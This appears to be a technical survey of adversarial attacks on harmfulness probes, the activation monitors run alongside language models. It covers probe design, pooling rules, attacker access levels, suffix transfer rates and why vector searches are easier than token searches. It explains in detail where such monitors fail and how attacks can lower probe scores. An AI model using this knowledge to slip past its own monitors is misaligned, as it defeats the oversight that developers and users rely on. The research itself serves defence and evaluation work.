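# Embedding, Soft-Prompt and Hard-Token Attacks on Language Model Harmfulness Probes

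## What a harmfulness probe reads and what an attacker can change

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that scores a language model's internal activations for signs of misuse. Developers run probes alongside a model as monitors. When the score passes a threshold, the system can refuse the request, cut off the reply, or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check. The main advantage of a probe is that it adds little computation, because the model produces its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, puts the computation for a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier built on even a small language model.

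To get harmful help from a monitored model, an attacker must elicit a harmful answer while keeping the probe's score low. Researchers test whether this is possible by using an algorithm to optimize the input. Embedding attacks alter the vectors that represent the words, soft-prompt attacks add new vectors, and hard-token attacks use only text that a person could type. A probe might fail against altered vectors but resist typed text, so a claim that it withstands attack is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could change.

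### From text to activations

A language model computes with vectors, so text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The table typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of rows, but the vectors lie in a continuous space, so almost every point in that space corresponds to no token.

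The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small neural network transforms the result. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for a given token at a given layer, and most probes use activations from the residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives the width of the residual stream as 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for the two largest Qwen2.5 models in the study. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every vocabulary entry, picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

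In these models, the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Adding text after a request therefore doesn't change any of the activations on the request itself, but adding text before it can change all of them.

### The score

The simplest harmfulness probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

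$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

In a simplified example, the activation has three numbers, $h = (2.0,\ 0.5,\ 1.0)$, and the probe has weights $w = (0.5,\ -1.0,\ 2.0)$ and offset $b = -1.0$. The products are 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, which sum to 2.5, and adding the offset gives a score of 1.5. Many probes then apply the logistic function, which turns 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82. If the threshold is a score of zero, which is equivalent to a probability of one half, the probe flags this token.

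The weights define a flat boundary in activation space, and the score is the signed distance from that boundary multiplied by the length of $w$. As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the activation above with $(4.0,\ 1.5,\ 1.0)$ moves the vector a long way but keeps the score at 1.5. A real activation has thousands of such directions, so one linear score captures very little of what the model has computed.

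The weights come from labelled examples, and a few hundred are often enough. Tsatsos fits a logistic regression to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public set that mixes safe prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) uses an even simpler method, subtracting the average activations for 100 harmless requests from the average for 100 harmful ones and taking the resulting direction as $w$.

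A small neural network can replace the weighted sum. The usual form, the multilayer perceptron or MLP probe, is

$$\text{score} = a \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(A h) + b$$

where the matrix $A$ turns the activation into a set of intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $a$ weights what remains. The zeroing step lets the boundary bend. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes another way to get a more complicated boundary, which is to fit several probes at the same layer, 16 in its main non-linear version, and flag a token if any one of them fires.

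The choice of layer matters at least as much as the formula. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a probe on a middle layer with one on an early layer, using AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The middle-layer probe scored 0.933 and the early-layer probe 0.643. The early-layer probe scored 0.866 at telling two harmless collections of text apart, so it was largely a topic detector. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the choice by joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, and their probe did worse when it used fewer layers.

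Harmfulness probes may work better on MLP outputs than on the residual stream. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, built probes on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in each layer. On chemical-weapons requests, probes on the MLP outputs beat those on the residual stream by roughly 7 to 12 points of AUROC, measured only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

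### Prompt or reply, mean or maximum

A prompt probe can finish before the model starts generating a reply. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which studies malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent processes, uses one activation from the end of the prompt. Tsatsos averages over the last eight prompt tokens, and Schwarz keeps the first 64. Other probes score the tokens the model generates. Cunningham and colleagues compute a score throughout the exchange, so their system can stop a reply partway.

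An attacker has more control over what a prompt probe reads than over what a reply probe reads. The user chooses every token that a prompt probe scores, apart from the developer's formatting. The model writes the reply, which must contain the harmful content in some form for the attack to succeed. An attacker can ask for a disguised reply, but disguise tends to make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured two such attacks on a graduate-level science test, where Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other.

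A 200-token prompt yields 200 scores, and a pooling rule combines them into one score that decides whether the probe flags the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the token from the worked example, which scores 1.5, and two others that score −1.0 and −1.5. Mean pooling gives −0.33, so the prompt passes, while maximum pooling gives 1.5, so the probe flags it. Many rules fall between these two, such as averages that give more weight to high-scoring tokens, or averaging the scores over short stretches of tokens and taking the highest average.

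Mean pooling works poorly on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some short and some buried in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones. A linear probe that instead took the maximum of a moving average of its scores missed 1.73% of the long attacks, but it also flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

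He et al. attribute such false alarms to rules that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result, so one technical term in a legitimate biology question can trigger the probe. They instead average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens each, which requires evidence in more than one place.

Papers also differ in whether they pool before or after scoring. With a linear probe, the order doesn't matter for a mean, so averaging the activations before scoring gives −0.33 again, but it does matter for a maximum. Schwarz takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens and scores the resulting vector, which may not match any single token's activation. If the other two activations in the example are $(0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$ and $(1.0,\ 1.0,\ 0)$, the coordinate-wise maximum is $(2.0,\ 1.0,\ 1.0)$ and its score is 1.0, whereas the maximum of the token scores was 1.5. "Max-pooled"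 can refer to either method, so two probes described that way may not be directly comparable.

### Three kinds of optimized input

An *embedding perturbation* changes the embeddings of the tokens already in the prompt without adding or removing positions. The altered vectors need not match any row of the embedding table, so an attacker usually can't produce them by typing text. The attacker has to change the vectors between the table and the first layer, which ordinarily requires running the model themselves.

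A *soft prompt* adds a block of learned vectors before or after the request and leaves the request's own embeddings unchanged. These vectors need not match real tokens either, and the attacker needs the same kind of entry point.

A *hard-token suffix* is a string of real vocabulary tokens, found by search, that the attacker adds to the end of the prompt. The attacker can enter it through an ordinary text box, but the tokens must stay the same when they are written out as text and tokenized again, and some strings change. An unrestricted search tends to produce gibberish, which a person or a simple filter may notice. A *fluency constraint* requires the suffix to read like ordinary text, which rules out most of the strings the search could otherwise use.

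In the literature, "embedding suffix" and "soft prompt" often both mean a block of learned vectors attached to the input. From here on, *soft prompt* means any such block, wherever it is placed, and *embedding perturbation* means only a change to vectors that were already there. The distinction matters because an embedding perturbation overwrites the representation of the request, while a soft prompt leaves the original embeddings in place for the model to process.

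Every fluent suffix is a hard-token suffix, and every hard-token suffix corresponds to a soft prompt whose vectors are all rows of the embedding table. So for a given length and position, the best possible soft prompt is at least as good for the attacker as the best possible suffix. This comparison doesn't cover how easily an algorithm can find either one.

The forward flow of information also limits what each kind of attack can do to a prompt probe. An embedding perturbation can change the activations on the request directly, and so can a soft prompt placed before it. Anything appended after the request can affect only its own positions and later ones. If a linear probe takes the maximum of its token scores over the whole prompt, no suffix can bring the result below the highest score the request already had. Mean pooling has no such lower bound, and neither does Schwarz's coordinate-wise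 maximum, because a larger value in a coordinate with a negative weight lowers the score. Even with the lower bound, the probe may miss the request if its threshold is too high.

### Detection when nobody is attacking

The table gives a baseline for measuring how far an attack lowers detection. It lists recent detection results for plain harmful requests, along with the share of benign prompts that the same probe flagged at the same threshold.

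| Study and model | Harmful requests flagged | Easier benign prompts flagged | Harder benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos, four open base models | 59–81% | 0–3% (everyday instructions) | 29–42% (harmless but alarming) |
| Schwarz, five open models | 94–98% | 0–1.2% (safe XSTest prompts) | 69–99% (same topic as a harmful request) |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, middle-layer probe | 89% | about 2% (general instructions) | 26% (the benchmark's own benign prompts) |
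| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 0.7% (ordinary short prompts) | 6.7% (legitimate security questions) |

The rows use different harmful requests, so the second column can't be used to rank the probes. The last two columns are more informative. In every row, the false-positive rate is higher, sometimes far higher, when the benign prompts resemble the harmful ones.

Schwarz tested this with probes from five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two of them community versions with modified refusal behavior. On 320 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 250 safe prompts from XSTest, the probes had a nearly perfect AUROC of at least 0.996. Schwarz then applied them, without changing their thresholds, to 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in whether the requested action was harmful. The Llama probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of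 the 70 harmless ones. Alternative probes fitted to the same broad training data, including small neural networks, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The activations do contain the missing distinction. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs from three of the models, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The failure comes mostly from what probes learn from the broad training data. Tsatsos found a related problem by comparing probes with a classifier that used only the prompt's text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's on XSTest. On OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 and was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B.

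Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A detection rate therefore needs to be reported with a named benign dataset. It is usually given as recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases flagged when the threshold allows a set share of false alarms. A probe that flags nearly everything on a sensitive topic will also be harder to get past, so a robustness figure alone doesn't show how often the probe flags legitimate requests.

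A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. On biological-weapons material, He et al. report AUROCs of 98.21% for Llama-3.1-8B, 97.72% for Qwen3-8B and 98.39% for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over two test sets. When AUROC was restricted to low false-positive rates, the Llama probe scored 96.00% on one test set but 68.29% on the other, which contains realistic biology conversations. The restricted figure is more relevant because few operators could tolerate false alarms on a tenth of their traffic.

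Replayed jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to get around a model's safeguards, are a somewhat harder test. Cunningham and colleagues ran their all-layer probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That is a strong result for a linear probe, but the recordings were fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how the probe would perform against an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defense and works against it.

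### Probes in Gemini

Google has deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues describe the research that informed the deployment. Their research focuses on cyberattack requests and covers only prompts. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions, and both sound like ordinary programmers.

Their threshold rule minimizes a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Since real attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would produce far more false alarms than true detections.

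The probe selected for further tests passes each activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. Trained only on shorter prompts, it missed 3.03% of attacks in long contexts and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but took about 22 times the resources. The selected probe did much worse on conversations that turned malicious over several turns, missing 26.25% of them. On a set of published jailbreaks it missed 2.41%, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48%.

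The researchers also tried the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where it decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. In a month-long background trial of Anthropic's similar design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. An attacker facing a cascade may have to get past the second classifier as well, so a success rate against the probe alone does not carry over to the whole system. Kramár and colleagues report that their new probes handle long and varied prompts better but do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

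## Who could mount each attack

An attacker's options depend on what they can send to the model and what they can observe in return. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can inspect every number it computes on their own machine. The same person can send only text to a copy that a company hosts behind a text box.

### What an attacker can observe

An attacker who has the model's weights can run the model, record its activations and compute gradients, which show how an output would change if each input number changed slightly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) calls this white-box access and treats it as the default for open-weight models.

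Some interfaces return only the probabilities of possible next tokens. From these, an attacker can tell when a change to the prompt has made a harmful answer more likely, even while the model still refuses. Other interfaces return only text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) defines this as black-box access, in which the attacker sees replies but no weights, gradients or raw output scores.

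A probe's weights are of little use to an attacker without the model, because the score depends on the model's activations. An attacker with both can compute any input's score, and the gradient of that score, without contacting the provider. An attacker with only the model could train a substitute probe, but wouldn't know how closely it matched the real one.

An attacker learns much more from a numerical score than from a decision to block. Suppose the system blocks any prompt that scores above zero, and a change lowers a prompt's score from 1.5 to 1.2. An attacker who sees the score knows that the change helped, but one who sees only the decision can't tell, because the system blocks both versions. A monitored service doesn't need to show users the score, and they may not even know whether a refusal came from the model, the probe or a second classifier. Failed attempts also add expense and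 risk detection, and Luo and Han limit the number of queries in their tests to reflect both.

An attacker who can only send text may still get past a probe. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful cyberattack requests and checked automatically that the resulting answers were still harmful. Their selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten requests, compared with 8.58% of the short attacks in their ordinary test set. Revising each request using feedback was not significantly better than rewriting it once.

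The table shows the access each kind of input usually requires. Its last column lists what the attacker needs besides the access in the previous column.

| Input | What the attacker must be able to send | Access used to make the model comply | Further access used to keep the probe quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding perturbation | Vectors in place of the prompt's own embeddings | Model weights and gradients | Probe weights, or its numerical score for a slower search |
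| Soft prompt | Extra vectors alongside the prompt | Model weights and gradients | Probe weights, or its numerical score for a slower search |
| Hard-token suffix | Text | Weights and gradients, output probabilities, or a suffix found on another model | Probe weights or score; block decisions give a weaker signal |
| Fluent suffix | Text | Any of the above, or text replies alone if a language model proposes the wording | Probe weights or score; block decisions give a weaker signal |

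These are typical requirements, not strict minimums. An attacker who can submit vectors could in principle search by trial and error without gradients, and a text attack might get past a probe by luck.

More access doesn't guarantee more success either. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient-guided token search with a black-box method in which one language model writes candidate text and another rates the results. On Qwen3-4B, the black-box method succeeded nearly twice as often. They attribute this to the gradient-guided search being unstable under a reasonable computing budget. They tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and their experiments did not involve a probe.

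### Where an attacker can enter vectors

A text-only service looks up the embeddings itself, so the first layer receives only rows of the embedding table. Even an attacker who knew exactly which vectors would work would have no way to submit them. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason researchers had paid little attention to embedding attacks, since most were interested in attacks that would work on closed models through an API, the interface other programs use to send requests.

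Anyone who runs an open-weight model or steals the weights of a closed one can bypass the embedding lookup and supply vectors directly. An employee of the developer or the hosting company may be able to do the same on an internal copy, perhaps with the probe still running. Customers of a hosted service could also do so if its interface accepted embeddings.

Accepting images or audio partly removes the protection that text-only access gives. In many models that accept images, an encoder converts the pixels into vectors that enter the language model alongside the text embeddings, so an attacker who chooses the pixels has some control over the vectors. Schwinn and colleagues point out that such inputs expose the system to the weaknesses of models with continuous inputs, which have long been known in computer vision. The encoder can't produce every possible vector, so an image gives the attacker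 less freedom than a soft prompt. A provider that has tested a probe only on text still can't assume that the result holds for images.

### Running the model without the probe

The main objection to embedding attacks on probes is that anyone with the weights can leave the probe out. The probe reads the model's activations, but the model can produce an answer without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe external filters as "trivial" to disable for users with access to the model, and add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly notes that input and output restrictions depend on the developer controlling the interface, which open release gives up.

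The objection is correct for someone running their own copy of the model, who can delete the probe and so gains nothing from evading it. They may still use an embedding attack to overcome the model's refusals. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft Prompt Threats* that learned vectors could do this with less computation than fine-tuning and at least as much success.

The objection is weaker when the attacker can supply vectors but can't change the monitoring. An employee might be allowed to run experiments on a monitored model but not to turn the monitor off. A customer of a service that accepts embeddings would be in the same position. These cases are possible, but they involve far fewer people than the public release of a model's weights does.

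Weights can also help someone attack a copy of the model that another person runs. Hofer and colleagues study an attacker who plants text in an email, document or web page for someone else's agent to read. The attacker may have the weights of the same open model, but removing a probe from their own copy does not remove it from the victim's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. In both situations, the attacker can search for an attack with full access to their own model but must deliver it as text, which makes it a hard-token attack.

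### Embedding attacks as stress tests

Researchers also use embedding attacks as worst-case tests, which don't have to imitate a realistic attacker. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares such testing to designing a building for several times its expected load. A developer has both the model and the probe, so it can run the test even if no outsider could. Every suffix corresponds to some soft prompt, so a probe that withstood every possible soft prompt of a given length and position would also withstand every suffix of that length in that position.

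No experiment can try every soft prompt, so the test's practical value depends on whether the attacks researchers find predict the ones they miss. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered the model's embeddings, later activations or weights. Versions that were more vulnerable to embedding perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. An embedding attack could therefore be a warning sign of undiscovered text attacks.

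A worst-case test should also be at least as damaging as the attacks it stands in for. In this experiment, only fine-tuning came close. The better of two fine-tuning methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 versions, and tampering attacks in general correlated less strongly with that attack. In a separate test of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, which they attribute to the small number of models. They also limited the size of their embedding perturbations, so those were not the worst possible. These results all concern the model's answers, and a probe's score might follow a different pattern.

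The reply also doesn't account for reworded requests. *MixAT* (2025) evaluated a version of Llama3-8B trained to resist small embedding perturbations, using 40 harmful requests. The training cut the success rate of suffix attacks from 47.5% to 7.5%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request, went from 67.5% to 70%, a difference of one request. This is probably because the training covered only the area around each request's original embeddings, and a rewritten request can lie well outside it. A probe tested only with small changes to the original embeddings could likewise miss reworded requests.

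*SecPO* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that embedding attacks are good substitutes for text. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injection, using six ways of adding embedding attacks to the training. Injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text examples alone. The differences are small, but none of the six versions protected better against text injections than the simpler method, even though embedding attacks are more powerful than text. This evidence concerns using embedding attacks to train a defense, not to test one, and the model had no probe.

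Embedding tests are therefore most useful alongside text tests. A developer that relies on embedding tests alone assumes a link between the two kinds of test that researchers have observed in only some experiments.

### Moving an attack to another model

An attacker without access to the target's weights can use a different model to search for an attack and hope that it transfers. This is rarely an option for soft prompts, because each model learns its own embedding space, and the vectors may not even have the right number of dimensions for the target.

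Even when two models' embedding vectors have the same length, their coordinates can mean different things. If someone copied a model, moved the first coordinate of every embedding to the end, and rearranged the other weights to match, the copy would give the same answers to the same text. But if the soft prompt vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) worked on the original, the copy would need (−1.2, 0.7, 0.3). Separately trained models differ in much more complicated ways. A soft prompt is more likely to work on a fine-tuned version of the same model, whose embedding table may have changed very little.

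A token suffix avoids this problem because it is text. Another model may split the suffix into different tokens but can still process it. Early results suggested that suffixes transferred well between models. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues cited work in which suffixes found on models with 7 billion parameters also worked on the largest proprietary models of the time, including GPT-4.

More recent results are mixed, with low success rates on newer proprietary models. Luo and Han tried existing optimized suffixes on 100 harmful requests, using 15 queries per request, both with the suffixes and with the plain requests. They counted a success if any query worked. *MixAT* includes a smaller test of suffixes found on Zephyr-7B, an open model. Hofer and colleagues tested injections containing token strings optimized on Qwen3-4B.

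| Study | Target model | Success of transferred attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Han | GPT-3.5 | 99% | 56% for plain requests |
| Luo and Han | GPT-4o | 15% | 7% for plain requests |
| Luo and Han | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 5% for plain requests |
| *MixAT* | Llama3-8B | 25% | 25% for plain requests; 47.5% for suffixes made for this model |
| Hofer and colleagues, one task | Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 61.3% on the source model |
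| Hofer and colleagues, many tasks | Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 47.5% on the source model |
| Hofer and colleagues, both versions | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | 61.3% and 47.5% on the source model |

The comparison with plain requests matters because some models comply without any attack. The suffixes did not raise the overall success rate on Llama3-8B, so the 25% rate there is not evidence of partial transfer. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, attacks optimized to work across many tasks kept about three quarters of their success on the larger Qwen model, while those optimized for one task kept about two fifths. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable than the other proprietary models, with success rates of 1.9% for single-task attacks and 7.7% for many-task attacks.

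An attacker limited to text can still be dangerous despite low transfer rates. Luo and Han also tested an attack that combines a written template with an optimized suffix, and it succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. With 36 queries per request, the best template-only attack reached 60% on the same model and 98% on GPT-4o. Both models have since been superseded, so these figures can't be applied to current ones.

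In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why some suffixes transfer and others don't. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

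A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's activation away from its "refusal direction". Ball and colleagues compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, much as Schwarz does to build a linear probe. A suffix that transfers might therefore also lower the score of such a probe. But it might not, because Ball and colleagues use only the prompt's final token, while Schwarz's probe pools over the first 64 tokens, which may not include any of the suffix.

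All the transfer rates in the table measure how often the model complied or carried out the injected instruction, whether or not a probe would have detected the attack. Requiring the same attacks to evade a probe as well could lower their success rates but not raise them.

Poor transfer can also make a probe look stronger than it is. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) used suffixes optimized on Mistral-7B to test its proposed probe-based defense on several other models. None of the suffixes made Gemma comply. A probe that flags those prompts has detected failed attacks, which may be easier to recognize than successful ones. To interpret a detection rate on suffixes optimized on another model, a reader needs to know how often they worked on the target model with the probe turned off.

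## Why vectors are easier to search than tokens

The best soft prompt of a given length is at least as good for an attacker as the best token suffix of that length, but the attacker still has to find an input that works. That search usually takes far less compute with vectors than with tokens. A token attack on a probe may fail because no suitable suffix exists, or only because the search didn't find one.

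### Small steps and jumps

An attacker searching over either vectors or tokens tries to lower a loss, which measures how far the current input is from producing the result they want. With vectors, the algorithm runs the model forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) applies this method to the embeddings already in a prompt and attributes its fast convergence to the smoothness of the search space.

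An attacker can't change a token slightly, because swapping it for another replaces its embedding with a different row of the embedding table. The gradient at the original embedding may poorly predict the loss at the new one.

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the loss is $(x - 0.3)^2$. The current token is at $x = 0$, and the only other token is at $x = 1$. At 0, the loss is 0.09 and the slope is −0.6, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the loss. A vector search can step to 0.1, where the loss is 0.04, and continue to the minimum at 0.3. Swapping the tokens raises the loss to 0.49, even though a linear estimate from the slope at 0 gives a decrease of 0.6.

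The standard way to find suffixes is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes less compute. The prediction needn't be exact, because the algorithm still chooses a swap by its measured loss.

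Most of the computation goes into testing the token swaps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports how many passes through the model each kind of attack needed when used to make training examples. A small embedding perturbation took 10 forward and 10 backward passes. A short GCG run from an earlier training method took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, 128.5 times the total. These counts compare only computation, and the two attacks may differ in strength. A full GCG attack can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. Because such attacks take so much computation, Xhonneux and colleagues tested their trained models on only 40 harmful requests.

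The gradient-based shortlist is itself unreliable. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used token search for interpretability rather than attack, looking for text that strongly activates a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B (a direction in activation space that seems to represent one concept). About as many of the helpful swaps on the shortlist had low gradient rankings as high ones, although the top-ranked swaps contributed a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the researchers instead drew candidates from the model's next-token predictions, they found many helpful swaps with poor gradient rankings.

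Repeated GCG runs from the same starting text also gave different results, with a median spread of 20% of the feature's strongest known activation. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG tends to get stuck in local minima, where no swap it tries improves the text even though better text exists. Their method keeps several separate groups of candidates to avoid this, and it beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. A single failed GCG run is therefore weak evidence that no suitable text exists.

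### Counting the choices

The two searches also differ enormously in how much the attacker can adjust. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each embedding and 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. If an attacker adds a soft prompt of 16 positions and the computer stores each number in 16 bits, the attacker controls

$$16 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers}, \qquad 65{,}536 \times 16 = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bits}.$$

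A suffix of the same length offers one choice from the vocabulary at each position:

$$16 \times \log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16 \times 16.97 \approx 272 \text{ bits}.$$

The soft prompt has about 3,900 times as many bits as the hard-token prompt. The useful difference is smaller, because changing the last few bits of a number in the soft prompt usually doesn't affect the reply.

The space of vectors is larger than the space of tokens, but it is easier to search. The extra room makes it more likely that a good solution exists, and the gradient removes the need to try possibilities one by one. A single backward pass gives a slope for each of the 65,536 numbers, so the algorithm can adjust them all in the same step.

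The token space is smaller but still far too large to search exhaustively. There are about $5 \times 10^{81}$ possible 16-token suffixes. An attacker could swap a single token in any one of them in about 2 million ways, which is already too many to test at every step. If progress requires changing two tokens at once, there are about 2 trillion possible pairs of swaps.

### How much control the extra numbers give

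*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measured how much this difference in size affects attacks. Fort altered the first few tokens of a random text to try to make the model continue with a particular string of random tokens. Fort calls the continuous version an activation attack, but it changes the vectors immediately after the embedding lookup, so it is an embedding perturbation.

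In one demonstration, the prompt was "1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the first token's embedding made the model answer "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output a 40-token poem.

The longest continuation an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under the attacker's control. Fort writes this as

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a,$$

where $a$ is the number of altered positions, $t_{\max}$ is the length at which the attack succeeds half the time, and $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that each altered position can dictate. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, $\kappa$ was about 120 to 130.

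Fort compared vectors with tokens on a much smaller model, Pythia-70M:

| Measure on Pythia-70M | Altered embeddings | Swapped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens dictated per input position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

An attacker could control about 24 output tokens by altering one embedding, but had to swap about 8 input tokens to control one output token. Altering embeddings therefore gave about 200 times as much control per input position.

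The second row compares the two attacks per bit. Each embedding in this model has 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits, while a choice from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens carries 15.6 bits. If every bit were equally useful, altering an embedding would give about 525 times as much control as swapping a token. The measured advantage was smaller because each token bit gave 2.6 times as much control as an embedding bit. Fort suggests that this is because the model was trained on real tokens, not arbitrary vectors. Altering embeddings still gave more control in this experiment because they have so many more bits to adjust.

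The results support Fort's broader hypothesis that models are vulnerable when an attacker controls many more input dimensions than the attack has to determine in the output. The bit count predicted the advantage of vectors to within a factor of three, which is fairly close for such a simple theory. However, the token search filled one position at a time with the best available token, so a better search might have needed fewer than 8 tokens. Fort also compared tokens with vectors on only one very small model. The ratio of 3,900 for Llama-3.1-8B comes from counting bits, so the real advantage of vectors on that model could be quite different.

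Forcing a model to output randomly chosen tokens isn't much like a jailbreak either. A jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful replies, but it has to overcome refusal training, which the Pythia models never had. None of Fort's experiments included a probe.

### Why rounding fails

An attacker who can send only text might search with vectors and then replace each vector with the nearest real token. This can fail. Suppose a simplified model has two-number embeddings and only three tokens, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The attacker controls one position, whose vector is $(x, y)$. The model produces the behavior the attacker wants if $x + y$ is at least 0.9, and the probe flags the input if either coordinate exceeds 0.6.

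| Input | $x + y$ | Larger coordinate | Behavior occurs | Probe flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Token (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Token (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Token (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | No | No |

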